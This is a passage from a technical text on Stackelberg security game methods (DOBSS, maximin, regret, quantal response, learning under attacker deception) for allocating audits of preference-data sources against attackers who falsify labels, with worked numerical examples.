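Earlier methods merged all the types into one attacker using the Harsanyi transformation. Each action of the merged attacker is a complete plan, such as "attack P if I am a promoter and V if I am a saboteur". The payoff table has a column for every plan, so ten types and five targets require nearly ten million columns. DOBSS keeps the types separate and uses one yes/no variable for each pair of type and target, or 50 in this case.

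Paruchuri and colleagues prove that keeping the types separate doesn't change the optimal policy. The merged attacker's payoff is the sum of the types' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and no type's payoff depends on what another type would do. If one type could do better by switching targets, the merged attacker could do better by changing that part of the plan. A plan is therefore a best response exactly when each part of it is a best response for its type.

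DOBSS still has to set the yes/no variables, and in the worst case the solver may have to try every combination. It usually avoids this by branch and bound, a search that fixes some of the variables, works out the best result still possible, and abandons those choices if a known solution is better.

In the example, suppose the solver has already found the policy that loses 1.9. If the promoter attacks V, the defender loses at least 3.75 to the promoter, as the table of ranges shows. The expected loss is then at least 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25, even if the saboteur does no harm, so the solver can discard both combinations in which the promoter attacks V. The combination in which both types attack P has a bound of 0.6 × 1.125 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.675. This is below 1.9, so the solver has to examine that combination, and it finds that the lowest achievable loss there is 2.5.

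Paruchuri and colleagues timed DOBSS on a game in which a robot patrols two houses and a burglar chooses one to rob. They averaged the times over 20 random games of each size and stopped any run after 30 minutes.

| Houses | DOBSS | One linear program per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds |
| 3 | 14 types in under 10 seconds | No more than 7 types within 30 minutes |
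| 4 | 14 types in under 400 seconds | No more than 5 types within 30 minutes |

The times come from a desktop computer with a Pentium 4 processor, so a current machine would be much faster. How quickly the times grow matters more than the times themselves. With seven houses, almost all the games with more than eight types reached the time limit, even with DOBSS.

The comparison also included ASAP, an earlier heuristic that limits how finely the defender can randomize. It was slower than DOBSS on average and often wrongly reported that no solution existed. It made this error in about 20% of the games with seven houses, and there was no way to predict the error before running the program. A defender who uses a heuristic should therefore compare the heuristic's policy with the exact answer on small cases.

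DOBSS accepts any payoff table, including those without the simple structure of a security game, so it can handle attackers who choose among whole plans, such as splitting 60 false labels among twelve accounts, or who may decide not to attack. However, the defender has to list all its own actions, which is impractical when choosing five of 50 batches to audit. When the ordinary security game fits, the defender can instead use the same yes/no variables in a program written in terms of audit probabilities.

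### Turning probabilities into a schedule

The calculation gives a probability for each target, but the defender has to send particular reviewers to particular batches. This is easy with one team and two sources. If the probability for P is 1/6, the defender can roll a die each period and audit P if it shows a one.

The draws have to be independent. If the defender draws once a week, there is an 11% chance that P goes twelve weeks without an audit. A manager might want to send the team to P after such a gap, but an attacker who expected that correction could attack P right after an audit, when another is unlikely.

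When several audits are interchangeable, one random number is enough to choose all the targets. Suppose five sources have audit probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to two audits. The defender lays segments of these lengths end to end on a line from 0 to 2, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and marks that point and the point one unit beyond it. If the number is 0.35, the marks fall at 0.35 and 1.35, in the first two segments, so the defender audits the first two sources. Each source is chosen with its assigned probability, and none is chosen twice, because no segment is longer than 1.

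Reviewers with different skills need more care. Suppose reviewer A can judge all three batches in a delivery and reviewer B only the last two, and the calculation gives these probabilities:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of an audit | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the defender drew a batch for each reviewer separately, both reviewers would get the same batch 24% of the time. Batch 2 would then have a 58% chance of an audit instead of 70%, and batch 3 a 68% chance instead of 80%. The defender should draw a joint assignment instead:

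| Probability | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
| 0.3 | Batch 1 | Batch 3 |
| 0.3 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
| 0.2 | Batch 3 | Batch 2 |

This lottery gives every entry in the first table its exact probability and never sends both reviewers to one batch. Korzhyk and colleagues (2010) used the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem to show that such a lottery always exists when each reviewer takes one target at a time. An algorithm can find the lottery in polynomial time, and the number of assignments it lists grows at most with the square of the combined number of reviewers and targets.

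The guarantee can fail when one audit covers several targets. Suppose two vendors each deliver a batch about code and a batch about medicine. One reviewer audits both batches from one vendor, and another audits both batches on one subject. If each reviewer chooses between their two options with a fair coin toss, each has a 1/2 chance of auditing any given batch. These probabilities add up to 1, which would make an audit certain if the reviewers never overlapped. But they always overlap on one batch, so they cover only three of the four, and each batch has a 75% chance of being audited.

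Korzhyk and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that a linear program can return probabilities that no schedule achieves. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when different reviewers can cover different pairs of targets, even with a single attacker type. A defender can avoid the problem by assigning batches one at a time. If that isn't practical, the defender should list the possible joint assignments and use them to calculate the policy.

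### How the problem grows with sources and types

If there are n targets and K attacker types, there are n^K combinations of responses and n × K yes/no variables.

| Targets | Attacker types | Combinations | Yes/no variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | about 10 trillion | 200 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |

Adding a type multiplies the number of combinations by n, so the number of types usually matters more than the number of targets. A buyer with 20 data sources who worries about a promoter, a saboteur and a compromised platform has to solve at most 8,000 small linear programs, which an ordinary computer can do without DOBSS.

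Larger problems need the later solvers. Jain and colleagues report that DOBSS could not solve games with more than ten types when the players had 20 actions, or more than 30 actions when there were five types. Their solver, HBGS, first solves smaller games that contain only some of the types. If a type would never choose a target in a small game, no combination that includes that choice can occur in the full game. With five types and ten actions each, ruling out two actions per type reduces the number of combinations from 100,000 to 32,768. Solving the small games also gives bounds like those in the example above. HBGS solved games with 50 types, and approximate versions ran about ten times faster but lost 1% to 2% of the defender's payoff.

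Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, report that all these methods reach their limit at about 50 types, even with only five actions per player. They attribute this partly to poor bounds. The usual way to get a bound is to temporarily let the yes/no variables in DOBSS take fractional values, but the result can be too optimistic to rule anything out. Their solver, HUNTER, computes tighter bounds and examines the most promising branches first, which made it orders of magnitude faster in their experiments.

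For an audit of annotator accounts, grouping similar accounts may help more than a better solver. Suppose 1,000 accounts fall into ten groups, and the accounts within each group have the same payoffs for the defender and for every attacker type. The defender loses nothing by auditing all the accounts in a group with the same probability, because an attacker who wanted that group would choose its least audited account. With three attacker types, the number of combinations of targets falls from a billion to 1,000. Real accounts are never exactly alike, so grouping introduces some error, but estimates of the attacker's payoffs are rarely precise enough to distinguish similar accounts.

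## Guarding against wrong payoffs and wrong probabilities

Against the promoter and the saboteur, the defender's best policy is to audit public data P with probability 1/6 and vendor data V with probability 5/6, which gives an expected loss of 1.9. That calculation uses seven estimates: six of what the attackers gain or lose, and one of how likely each attacker is. All seven are partly guesses, and the best policy is unusually sensitive to some of them.

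### How small errors change the result

At the optimum, the saboteur is exactly indifferent between P and V. If undetected poison at P is worth 1.1 to the saboteur instead of the estimated 1, an attack on P is worth 0.92 on average and an attack on V 0.83. The saboteur therefore attacks P, and the 10% error raises the defender's expected loss to 2.5. Auditing P with probability 0.17 breaks the tie, but it protects the defender only if the estimate is less than about 2.5% too low.

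Other errors do no harm. If the saboteur gains less from P than the defender thinks, it stays at V and the loss is still 1.9. The promoter prefers P to V by 3.67 at this policy, so even a large mistake about its payoffs would not change its choice.

The probabilities of the two types matter in a different way. If the promoter's probability is w, the expected loss between the two switching points is

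3w × (1 − p) + 6 × (1 − w) × p = 3w + (6 − 9w) × p,

where p is the audit probability of P. As long as w is below 2/3, the loss grows with p, and the defender chooses the lowest value in the range, 1/6. Above 2/3 it falls with p, and the best choice jumps to the other end, 5/8. Two experts who put the promoter's probability at 65% and 68% would therefore recommend very different policies.

Both policies lose 2 when w is 2/3, so near that value a small mistake about w adds little to the loss by itself. The jump is dangerous because it leads to 5/8, where the promoter is indifferent. If the promoter chooses V, both attackers strike the more damaging source while the team is usually elsewhere, and the expected loss is 3.75.

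### The maximin policy

A defender who distrusts all seven estimates can use the maximin policy, which makes the loss equal at both sources:

3 × (1 − p) = 6p, which gives p = 1/3.

The expected loss is 2 regardless of where the attack falls or how probable each type is. The table compares this policy with others, and its second column uses the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Audit probability of P | Loss if the estimates are right | Loss if both types attack P | Loss if both types attack V |
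|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (optimum for the estimates) | 1.90 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 1/3 (maximin) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5/8 (optimum if w is above 2/3) | 2.18 | 1.13 | 3.75 |

Maximin ignores what the defender has learned about the attackers, though in this example that does little harm. Compared with maximin, using the estimates lowers the defender's loss by 0.1 if they are right and raises it by 0.5 if the saboteur turns to P. Maximin is therefore the better choice once the chance of that mistake exceeds one in six, which is not a high threshold when the estimates are experts' guesses.

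Knowing both attackers' payoffs exactly wouldn't improve the guarantee if the defender knew nothing about how likely each attacker was. When w is 2/3, the defender loses 2 under every policy between the switching points and at least 2.5 under any policy outside them.

Maximin still relies on the defender's own payoffs and on the detection rate. If audits catch only half of the attacks they inspect, the policy of 1/3 and 2/3 loses 4 when the attack is on V. The lowest loss the defender can then guarantee is 3, by always auditing V. That is also the best policy against the estimated promoter and saboteur, and it loses 3 there too, so at this detection rate the defender gains nothing from knowing the attackers' payoffs and would gain more from better reviewers.

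Errors about harm are easier to handle. If the harm from poison at V might be anywhere from 4 to 9, the defender can use 9 in the maximin calculation. The audit probability of P then falls to 1/4, and the loss can't exceed 2.25 as long as the true harm is within that range.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A defender who doesn't fully trust an estimate can replace it with a range. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013), the defender knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each attacker payoff. For any policy, these bounds give the attacker's lowest and highest average payoff for attacking each target. Let R be the largest of the lowest averages. The attacker can always get at least R somewhere, so it will never choose a target whose highest average is below R. Any other target might be attacked, so the defender picks the policy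 that gives it the best result when the attacker chooses the target that is worst for the defender.

Suppose experts say that undetected poison is worth between 1 and 1.5 to the saboteur at P and between 4 and 5 at V. The saboteur is certain to choose V only if

1.5 × (1 − p) ≤ 4p, or p ≥ 3/11.

Auditing P with probability 3/11 (about 27%) gives an expected loss of 1.96, provided that the promoter's payoffs and the probabilities are right. Being safe throughout the range adds 0.06 to the defender's expected loss. The result is only 0.04 better than maximin, so with honest ranges, most of the benefit of knowing the saboteur's payoffs is lost.

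This calculation treats the two attacker types separately and applies payoff ranges to only one of them. The method of Kiekintveld and colleagues has a single attacker. If its ranges are wide enough to include both the promoter and the saboteur (1 to 4 at P, 2 to 5 at V, and −1 to 0 if caught), it produces the maximin policy again.

The method is much faster than solving a game with many types. It uses binary search to find the highest payoff that the defender's budget can guarantee, and its running time grows with the square of the number of targets. In the experiments, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact solver needed for 300. The interval policies gave the defender a slightly lower payoff when the attacker's payoffs were exactly as estimated, but a better one in the worst case. A defender with thousands of annotator accounts could therefore run this calculation,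 but would have to supply payoff ranges for every account or group.

### Probabilities for the payoffs

A defender who can say which values within a range are more likely can use that information too. *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011) replaces each attacker payoff with a continuous probability distribution, which amounts to an infinite number of attacker types. Its most successful algorithm draws thousands of random attackers from these distributions. It starts with no audits and repeatedly adds a small amount of audit probability to whichever target most improves the defender's average result.

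They compared it with a defender who treats the mean of every distribution as the true payoff. In many of the games, this defender did worse than one who protected all targets equally. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* also reports that policies based on exact payoffs are very sensitive to error.

The promoter-and-saboteur example can reproduce this result. Suppose the saboteur's gain from P is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. The mean is still 1, so a defender who uses the mean audits P with probability 1/6. Half the time, the true gain is above 1 and the saboteur switches to P.

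| Policy | Audit probability of P | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean payoff | 17% | 2.20 |
| Even split | 50% | 2.10 |
| Maximin | 33% | 2.00 |
| Best for the distribution | 23% | 1.94 |

The estimate was right on average, but the policy was still the worst of the four. Errors in one direction cause large losses, which errors in the other direction don't offset because they bring no gains.

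The random games probably exaggerate how badly mean payoffs perform. Kiekintveld and colleagues drew the attacker's average rewards between 6 and 8 and its penalties between 2 and 4, so the targets were similar and a small error could easily change the attacker's choice. If one data source is far more attractive than the others, mean payoffs may be good enough.

In their 2013 paper, Kiekintveld and colleagues also tried replacing each distribution with a range around its mean and using the interval method. This did better than the sampling algorithm when the payoffs had uniform distributions, and slightly worse when they had bell-shaped ones. The comparison somewhat favors the interval method, because the researchers tried eight widths for the ranges and reported the best for each setting. A defender would have to find a suitable width by simulation. Still, if the results are this close,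 there is little reason to ask experts for the shape of a distribution when they can barely agree on its endpoints.

### Regret

Maximin can perform very badly when an attack on one target would do great damage whether or not the defender protects it. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets. At each target, the attacker's payoff could be anything from 0 to 10 if the attack succeeds and anything from −4 to 0 if it fails.

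| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, protected | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Defender's payoff, unprotected | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| Maximin policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax regret policy | 34% | 44% | 22% |

Under maximin, the defender always guards target 1, which raises the worst possible payoff from −7 to −6. If the attacker prefers target 2, the defender gets −6, but would have gotten 5 by guarding that target.

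The difference, 11, is the defender's regret, which is the best result it could have had if it had known the attacker's payoffs, minus the result it got. The minimax regret policy minimizes the largest possible regret. Here that minimum is 6.2, but the policy guarantees slightly less, about −6.7 instead of −6.

Maximin and minimax regret give almost the same policy against the promoter and the saboteur, because an audit prevents all the damage at either source. This is a counterexample to Nguyen and colleagues' view that maximin is too conservative in general. A defender would lose 1.125 if it knew it faced the promoter and 1 if it knew it faced the saboteur. The minimax regret policy audits P with probability 0.32 and has a largest regret of 0.92, while maximin audits P with probability 0.33 and has a largest regret of 1.

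The objection is serious when reviewers are much worse at detecting poison in one source than in another. Suppose they detect all the poison they inspect at P but only a tenth of what they inspect at V. Maximin then always audits V, where audits do little, and leaves P unprotected. If the estimates of the two attackers are right, the expected loss is about 4.0. Auditing P 43% of the time would reduce it to 3.3, while raising the worst possible loss only from 5.4 to 5.7.

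A defender can also use regret to decide which estimates to improve. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a defender who can ask an expert whether the payoffs at a target are above or below the middle of their ranges. With 20 targets, choosing questions by how much they might reduce the largest regret worked significantly faster than choosing at random. With five targets, the order of the questions hardly mattered. In the promoter-and-saboteur example, the useful questions are whether the saboteur gains more than a fifth as much from P as from V and whether the promoter's probability is above 2/3, while refining the promoter's payoffs would not help.

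Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin or the interval policy. The algorithm took about ten minutes for 50 targets on the computers of the time, so it suits auditing by source better than auditing by account.

### Attackers who usually choose the better target

All these methods assume that the attacker calculates correctly from some set of payoffs. In a quantal response model, attackers choose better targets more often, but not always. If A(t) is the attacker's average payoff at target t, the chance of an attack there is

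exp(λ × A(t)) / Σ exp(λ × A(s)),

where the sum runs over all targets s. With λ at zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the best response. With λ at 0.77, an attacker picks a target worth one point more about 2.2 times as often.

A quantal attacker who is indifferent between two targets attacks each with equal probability, so the defender does badly at the saboteur's switching point. At the original optimum, with λ = 0.77, the saboteur attacks P half the time and the promoter occasionally attacks V, giving an expected loss of 2.15. The best policy against such attackers audits P about 32% of the time and has an expected loss of 1.998. It is practically the same as the maximin policy.

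The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If the defender multiplies all the payoffs by ten, λ must be divided by ten to describe the same behaviour. Estimates of relative gains are therefore not enough here, though they are when the attacker always plays a best response. To set λ, the defender needs data on real choices, or at least a guess about how large a difference in payoff an attacker would notice.

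Most of the evidence comes from an eight-door treasure game like that of Pita and colleagues. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had 547 people play 11,102 games. λ was 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for past and present members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, who were more rational but still far from perfectly rational.

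The standard formula predicted people's choices poorly. It fitted the observed choices in only 8% of 100 test games. A revised version, which replaces the average payoff with a weighted sum, fitted 51%:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty).

The penalty is a negative number. By these weights, ten extra percentage points of protection deterred players about as much as a 2.7-point cut in reward. Rewards in these games went up to 10, so players strongly preferred weakly guarded doors.

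Nguyen and colleagues then compared a policy built on this formula with two others, DOBSS and MATCH. DOBSS assumes a perfectly rational attacker. MATCH is a robust policy with no model of behaviour. It limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake, in proportion to how much the attacker loses from it. If the defender may lose no more than the saboteur does, this rule would have the defender audit P at least 27% of the time.

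| Players and rival policy | Behavioural policy significantly better | No significant difference | Rival significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, MATCH | 13 games | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, DOBSS | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers, 24 doors, MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Same, formula refitted to 24 doors | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The clearest result is that DOBSS failed, even against trained experts. The behavioural policy's advantage over MATCH is less certain. It was smaller against the experts and in the larger game, where the weights came from different people or a different task. When the researchers also used the formula to tune MATCH, the behavioural policy led by only five games to three. They had also picked payoffs for which the policies differed noticeably, so an ordinary game would probably show smaller differences.

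The US Coast Guard uses quantal response in PROTECT, its patrol scheduler. In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report that the port of Boston adopted the system in April 2011, and they believe it was the first practical use of the model in security. Earlier systems at airports had assumed perfectly rational attackers. In simulations with various errors added, the quantal response policy performed significantly better than one that assumed perfect rationality. New York adopted PROTECT in early 2012, and The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* describes its extension to Los Angeles and Long Beach. These adoptions show that an agency can work with the model, but they are little evidence of how terrorists choose targets, let alone of how people choose which preference labels to falsify.

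### Several errors at once

A defender who protects against one kind of error may still be exposed to another. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) models a defender who is uncertain of the attacker's payoffs and carries out the plan imperfectly, and an attacker who misperceives the plan and isn't fully rational. In games with six targets and small errors of every kind, a policy that allowed for all the errors gave the defender a worst-case payoff of 0.19. The worst case was −0.06 for a policy that allowed only for errors in the attacker's payoffs, −0.26 for one that allowed only for errors in carrying out and observing the plan, and −0.97 for one that allowed only for limited rationality.

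The policy for limited rationality doesn't need a value of λ. It assumes only that an attacker never chooses a worse target more often than a better one. With the promoter and the saboteur, this assumption again leads to auditing P with probability 1/3.

Audits of preference data face at least as many errors at once. Reviewers fall behind schedule, contributors misjudge the audit rate, and detection varies with the attack. The simplest protection is to assume the lowest plausible detection rate for each source and count only the audits that reviewers will certainly complete.

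### Choosing a policy

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) sorts the available methods by what the defender can find out. Payoff ranges suit a defender who can bound the attacker's payoffs, and attacker types with assigned probabilities suit one who has good reason to believe those probabilities. A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can try to learn the payoffs, though the attacker may mislead the defender.

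The choice of model also depends on who the attackers are. A compromised supplier or an organized group has time to compare targets, so the defender should assume a best response and put ranges on the payoffs. Thousands of anonymous users will respond less exactly, and quantal response fits them better if the defender has records to estimate λ from. Without records, maximin or the weaker assumption about better and worse targets is safer than a λ taken from a treasure game.

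For an audit of preference data, maximin seems the right starting point, because the attackers' payoffs are the least reliable numbers in the game. The defender should calculate it with cautious detection rates and the upper end of each estimate of harm. It can then calculate the best policy for its estimates and compare two amounts: S, what that policy saves if the estimates are right, and E, the extra loss compared with maximin if they are wrong. The estimates are worth using only if the chance that they are wrong is below

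S / (S + E).

In the example, this is 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six. A defender who passes this test should still move far enough from any switching point that the attacker's choice stays the same across the experts' ranges. If maximin puts nearly all the audits where they prevent little damage, the defender should use minimax regret instead.

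## Learning from past attacks when the attacker may mislead

A defender who audits one batch after another can learn about the attacker's payoffs from past attacks as well as from experts' guesses. Each target an attacker chooses in response to a known audit policy is evidence of what the attacker wants. With enough of these choices, an algorithm can find the defender's best policy. But the algorithm assumes that each choice reflects the attacker's true payoffs, so an attacker who knows about the learning may gain by choosing other targets to mislead it.

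### Learning one attacker's payoffs

In the game with one reviewer and two batches, the attacker prefers batch A until its audit probability reaches 3/4. A defender who doesn't know this switching point can search for it. If the reviewer audits A half the time and the attacker still chooses A, the switching point must be above 1/2. The defender then tries the middle of the remaining range and repeats. Each response halves the range, so seven rounds narrow it to less than one percentage point.

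Letchford and colleagues extend this search to games of any size. Each attacker response corresponds to a region in the space of possible policies. Their algorithm tries random policies until it has a point in every region, then uses binary search to locate the boundaries between regions. Once it knows the boundaries, the defender can solve the usual linear programs. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds is at most

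F × k × log k + d × k² × L,

where k is the number of targets, d the number of actions the defender can take, L the number of bits of precision, and F is 1 divided by the share of the space that the smallest relevant region occupies. The defender has to observe only which target the attacker chose, but has to observe it correctly every time. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes games in which this algorithm fails.

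The bound is impractical for audits because d counts every possible set of audits, and there can be millions. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), search over audit probabilities instead, so the number of dimensions equals the number of targets, n. Their algorithm improves the policy within the regions it has already found and gives almost no protection to targets that nobody has attacked. An attack on one of those targets reveals a new region, and if none ever comes, the defender has nothing to gain by protecting them.

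The algorithm comes within ε of the best payoff, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds proportional to

n^6.5 × (log(n/(εδ)) + L).

It also requires that no relevant region be too small, because the defender can't find a response that the attacker gives only under one exact policy. The formula is polynomial, but for 20 targets n^6.5 alone is about 286 million. An algorithm in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) needs on the order of n² × L rounds, where L is the number of bits in each payoff. With 20 targets and 10-bit payoffs, that is about 4,000 rounds, or 77 years of weekly batches.

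The defender can also lose more by experimenting than it gains from what it learns. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example with two targets, one guard and two equally likely attacker types. The first type gains twice as much from target 1 as from target 2, and the second values them equally. If the guard covers target 1 with probability 3/5, the first type attacks target 1 and the second attacks target 2, so a single round identifies the attacker's type.

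Suppose the defender loses 1,000 from a successful attack on target 1 and 1 from a successful attack on target 2. The experiment has an expected loss of about 200, because the attacker strikes target 1 half the time and target 1 is unprotected two times in five. If the defender skips the experiment and covers target 1 with probability 2/3 in every round, both types attack target 2 and the expected loss is 0.67 per round. Knowing the type would reduce that to 0.58 on average, so it would take about 2,400 rounds to make up for the experiment's expected loss.

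### A changing sequence of attackers

Different people may attack different batches, so there may be no single set of payoffs to learn. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) assumes that each round brings one attacker from a known list of types, in an order the defender can't predict. The defender's regret is the total payoff that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total payoff the defender received.

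Suppose the promoter attacks in eight rounds and the saboteur in two. As before, one team covers either public data P or vendor data V. The four candidate policies are at the ends of the ranges between switching points, and ties break in the defender's favour.

| Audit probability of P | Loss per promoter attack | Loss per saboteur attack | Total loss over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
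| 1/6 | 2.5 | 1 | 22 |
| 5/8 | 1.125 | 3.75 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

A defender who used 1/6 throughout would have a regret of 5.5. The learning algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one policy per round with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the defender learns which type attacked, calculates the loss under each candidate, and reduces the weights of those with higher losses.

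If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the regret after T rounds with n targets and k types grows no faster than

√(T × n² × k × log(nk)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires the defender to learn each attacker's type. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, Balcan and colleagues prove a weaker bound of about T^(2/3) × n × k × log(nk)^(1/3). Their algorithm uses test policies in a few randomly timed rounds to estimate how common each type is. In each test round, it has to check only one chosen target, which would suit an auditor who can't inspect everything.

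These bounds guarantee little within the length of a normal contract. With 20 targets and three types, the first needs about 490,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.1, ignoring constants. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a much better bound of 2√(k/T), which doesn't depend on the number of targets, for a defender who can solve the game for any given mix of types. With three types, this bound still takes 1,200 rounds to reach 0.1, and after a year of weekly batches it is 0.48.

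The defender also needs the list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that regret can be as high as T/2 without one. In their example, each attacker strikes a harmless target only if the defender's policy lies within a certain interval, and each new interval is a randomly chosen half of the last one. The defender guesses the wrong half about every other time, although some policy lies inside all the intervals and would have lost nothing.

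### How pretending pays

All these results assume that attackers respond according to their real payoffs. Letchford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that the attacker is either new each round or ignores the future. In the two-batch game, the attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B. Gan and colleagues ask what happens if this attacker acts as though both batches were worth 1.

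The deceptive attacker switches from batch A to batch B once A's audit probability passes 1/2, so the defender's search finds a switching point of 1/2 instead of 3/4. The defender then audits each batch half the time. The attacker chooses A, which is consistent with the pretence because a real attacker of the imitated type would be indifferent between the two batches.

| | Honest attacker | Pretender |
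|---|---|---|
| Audit probabilities (A, B) | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Attacker's expected gain | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Defender's expected loss | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An attacker who pretends to value the batches equally doubles both its own gain and the defender's loss. As long as it keeps pretending, no amount of data will let the defender distinguish it from an attacker who really does value them equally.

The pretender gives up some gain while the defender is still learning. If the defender tries an audit probability of 0.6 for A, the pretender has to attack B for an expected gain of 0.6, although attacking A would bring 1.2. But once the defender settles on the even split, the pretender gains an extra 0.75 in every round, so a single round makes up for that loss. Gan and colleagues leave out losses during learning because they expect the defender to use the learned policy many times.

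### Why the best lie leads to maximin

The even split is also the maximin policy. Gan and colleagues prove that in any basic security game, an attacker who can imitate any type has an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin policy. The defender could have calculated that policy without observing any attacks.

The attacker can produce this result by acting as if its gains were exactly the defender's losses. The defender's best commitment against such an attacker is the maximin policy. Under that policy, the targets audited with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 are normally tied as the best choices for the attacker it is pretending to be, so the real attacker can strike whichever of them it prefers without revealing the pretence.

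No other lie can do better. If one did, the attacker would strike a target with a lower audit probability than under maximin, since lowering that probability is the only way to make the target more rewarding. The defender's expected loss there would then exceed the loss that maximin guarantees. But the defender chooses the best policy for the type it believes it faces, and would never choose one that does worse than maximin.

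Learning from attacks can therefore leave the defender worse off than ignoring them. If the promoter and the saboteur can each successfully pretend to want exactly what hurts the defender most, the defender loses 2 against both. Knowing the attacker's real type would reduce the loss to 1.125 or 1, depending on the type. If the defender had ignored the attacks and kept the best policy for the original estimates, it would have lost only 1.9.

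This lie works only if the defender believes a third type is possible. If the defender is certain that the attacker is either the promoter or the saboteur as described, the promoter would get −0.5 by imitating the saboteur, instead of 0.875, and the saboteur would get 0.375 by imitating the promoter, instead of 0.83. Neither gains by keeping up the imitation, so a short, reliable list of types can itself protect the defender.

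### Committing to a rule for using the data

The defender errs by always playing the best policy for the attacker type it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a rule that gives an audit policy for each type it might learn. The attacker knows the rule and chooses which type to imitate.

In the two-batch game, suppose the defender commits to auditing A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 49/100 whenever the attacker seems to value them equally. An attacker who really does value them equally would then strictly prefer B, so a pretender has to attack B as well. The pretender gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. If these are the only two possible types, the rule reduces the defender's loss to the first attacker from 0.50 to 0.25. It also adds 0.01 to the defender's loss when the attacker really does value the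 batches equally.

Changing a single policy isn't enough if the attacker can imitate other types. An attacker that pretended A was worth 1.1 instead of 1 would lead the defender to audit A with probability 0.52, and would gain 1.43. Taking 0.01 of coverage from B in every learned policy would be worse, because the defender would then audit A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.24 against an honest attacker. The attacker would switch to B, and the defender would lose 0.76.

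The defender therefore has to plan for all the types together. Gan and colleagues score a rule by dividing the defender's payoff against each type by what it would be if that type were honest, and taking the lowest ratio. If the defender gets 0 when an attack succeeds and 1 when it fails, then with the two types above, always playing the learned optimum scores 0.50/0.75, or 67%, and the 49/100 rule scores 0.49/0.50, or 98%.

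For a finite list of types, their algorithm finds the best rule in polynomial time. It starts with the type that would be best for the defender if honest and works down the list. For each type, it chooses enough coverage to keep the defender's payoff above the required share and to make the policy unattractive to the types already considered. Under the resulting rule, every type does best by being honest. For an unknown or infinite set of types, they suggest a heuristic that steers the attacker to one of the tied targets at random, usually one better for the defender, so a pretender can't count on attacking the target it wants.

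In randomly generated games, typically with 100 types, ten guards and 50 targets, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss was much larger when the researchers always included a type whose gains equal the defender's losses. In those games, the best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss, and the heuristic usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best rule. A defender can't easily rule out that type, because a saboteur may really have those payoffs.

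The fast algorithm depends on the structure of a security game. In their paper on imitative deception, Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the best rule for every general Stackelberg game. Games in which attackers choose among whole plans may lack the security-game structure, so the fast algorithm may not work for them. With only a few types, a mixed-integer program can still find the best rule.

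### Dropping the pretence

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever, but over a short contract the attacker may do better by dropping it. Suppose the defender audits P with probability 0.17 and is certain that the attacker is either the promoter or the saboteur. The saboteur would normally attack V for an expected gain of 0.85, but it can give up 0.02 and attack P instead. If it does, the defender concludes from this single observation that the attacker is the promoter, and raises the audit probability of P to nearly 5/8. The saboteur then attacks V and gains about 3.1, while the defender loses about 3.75.

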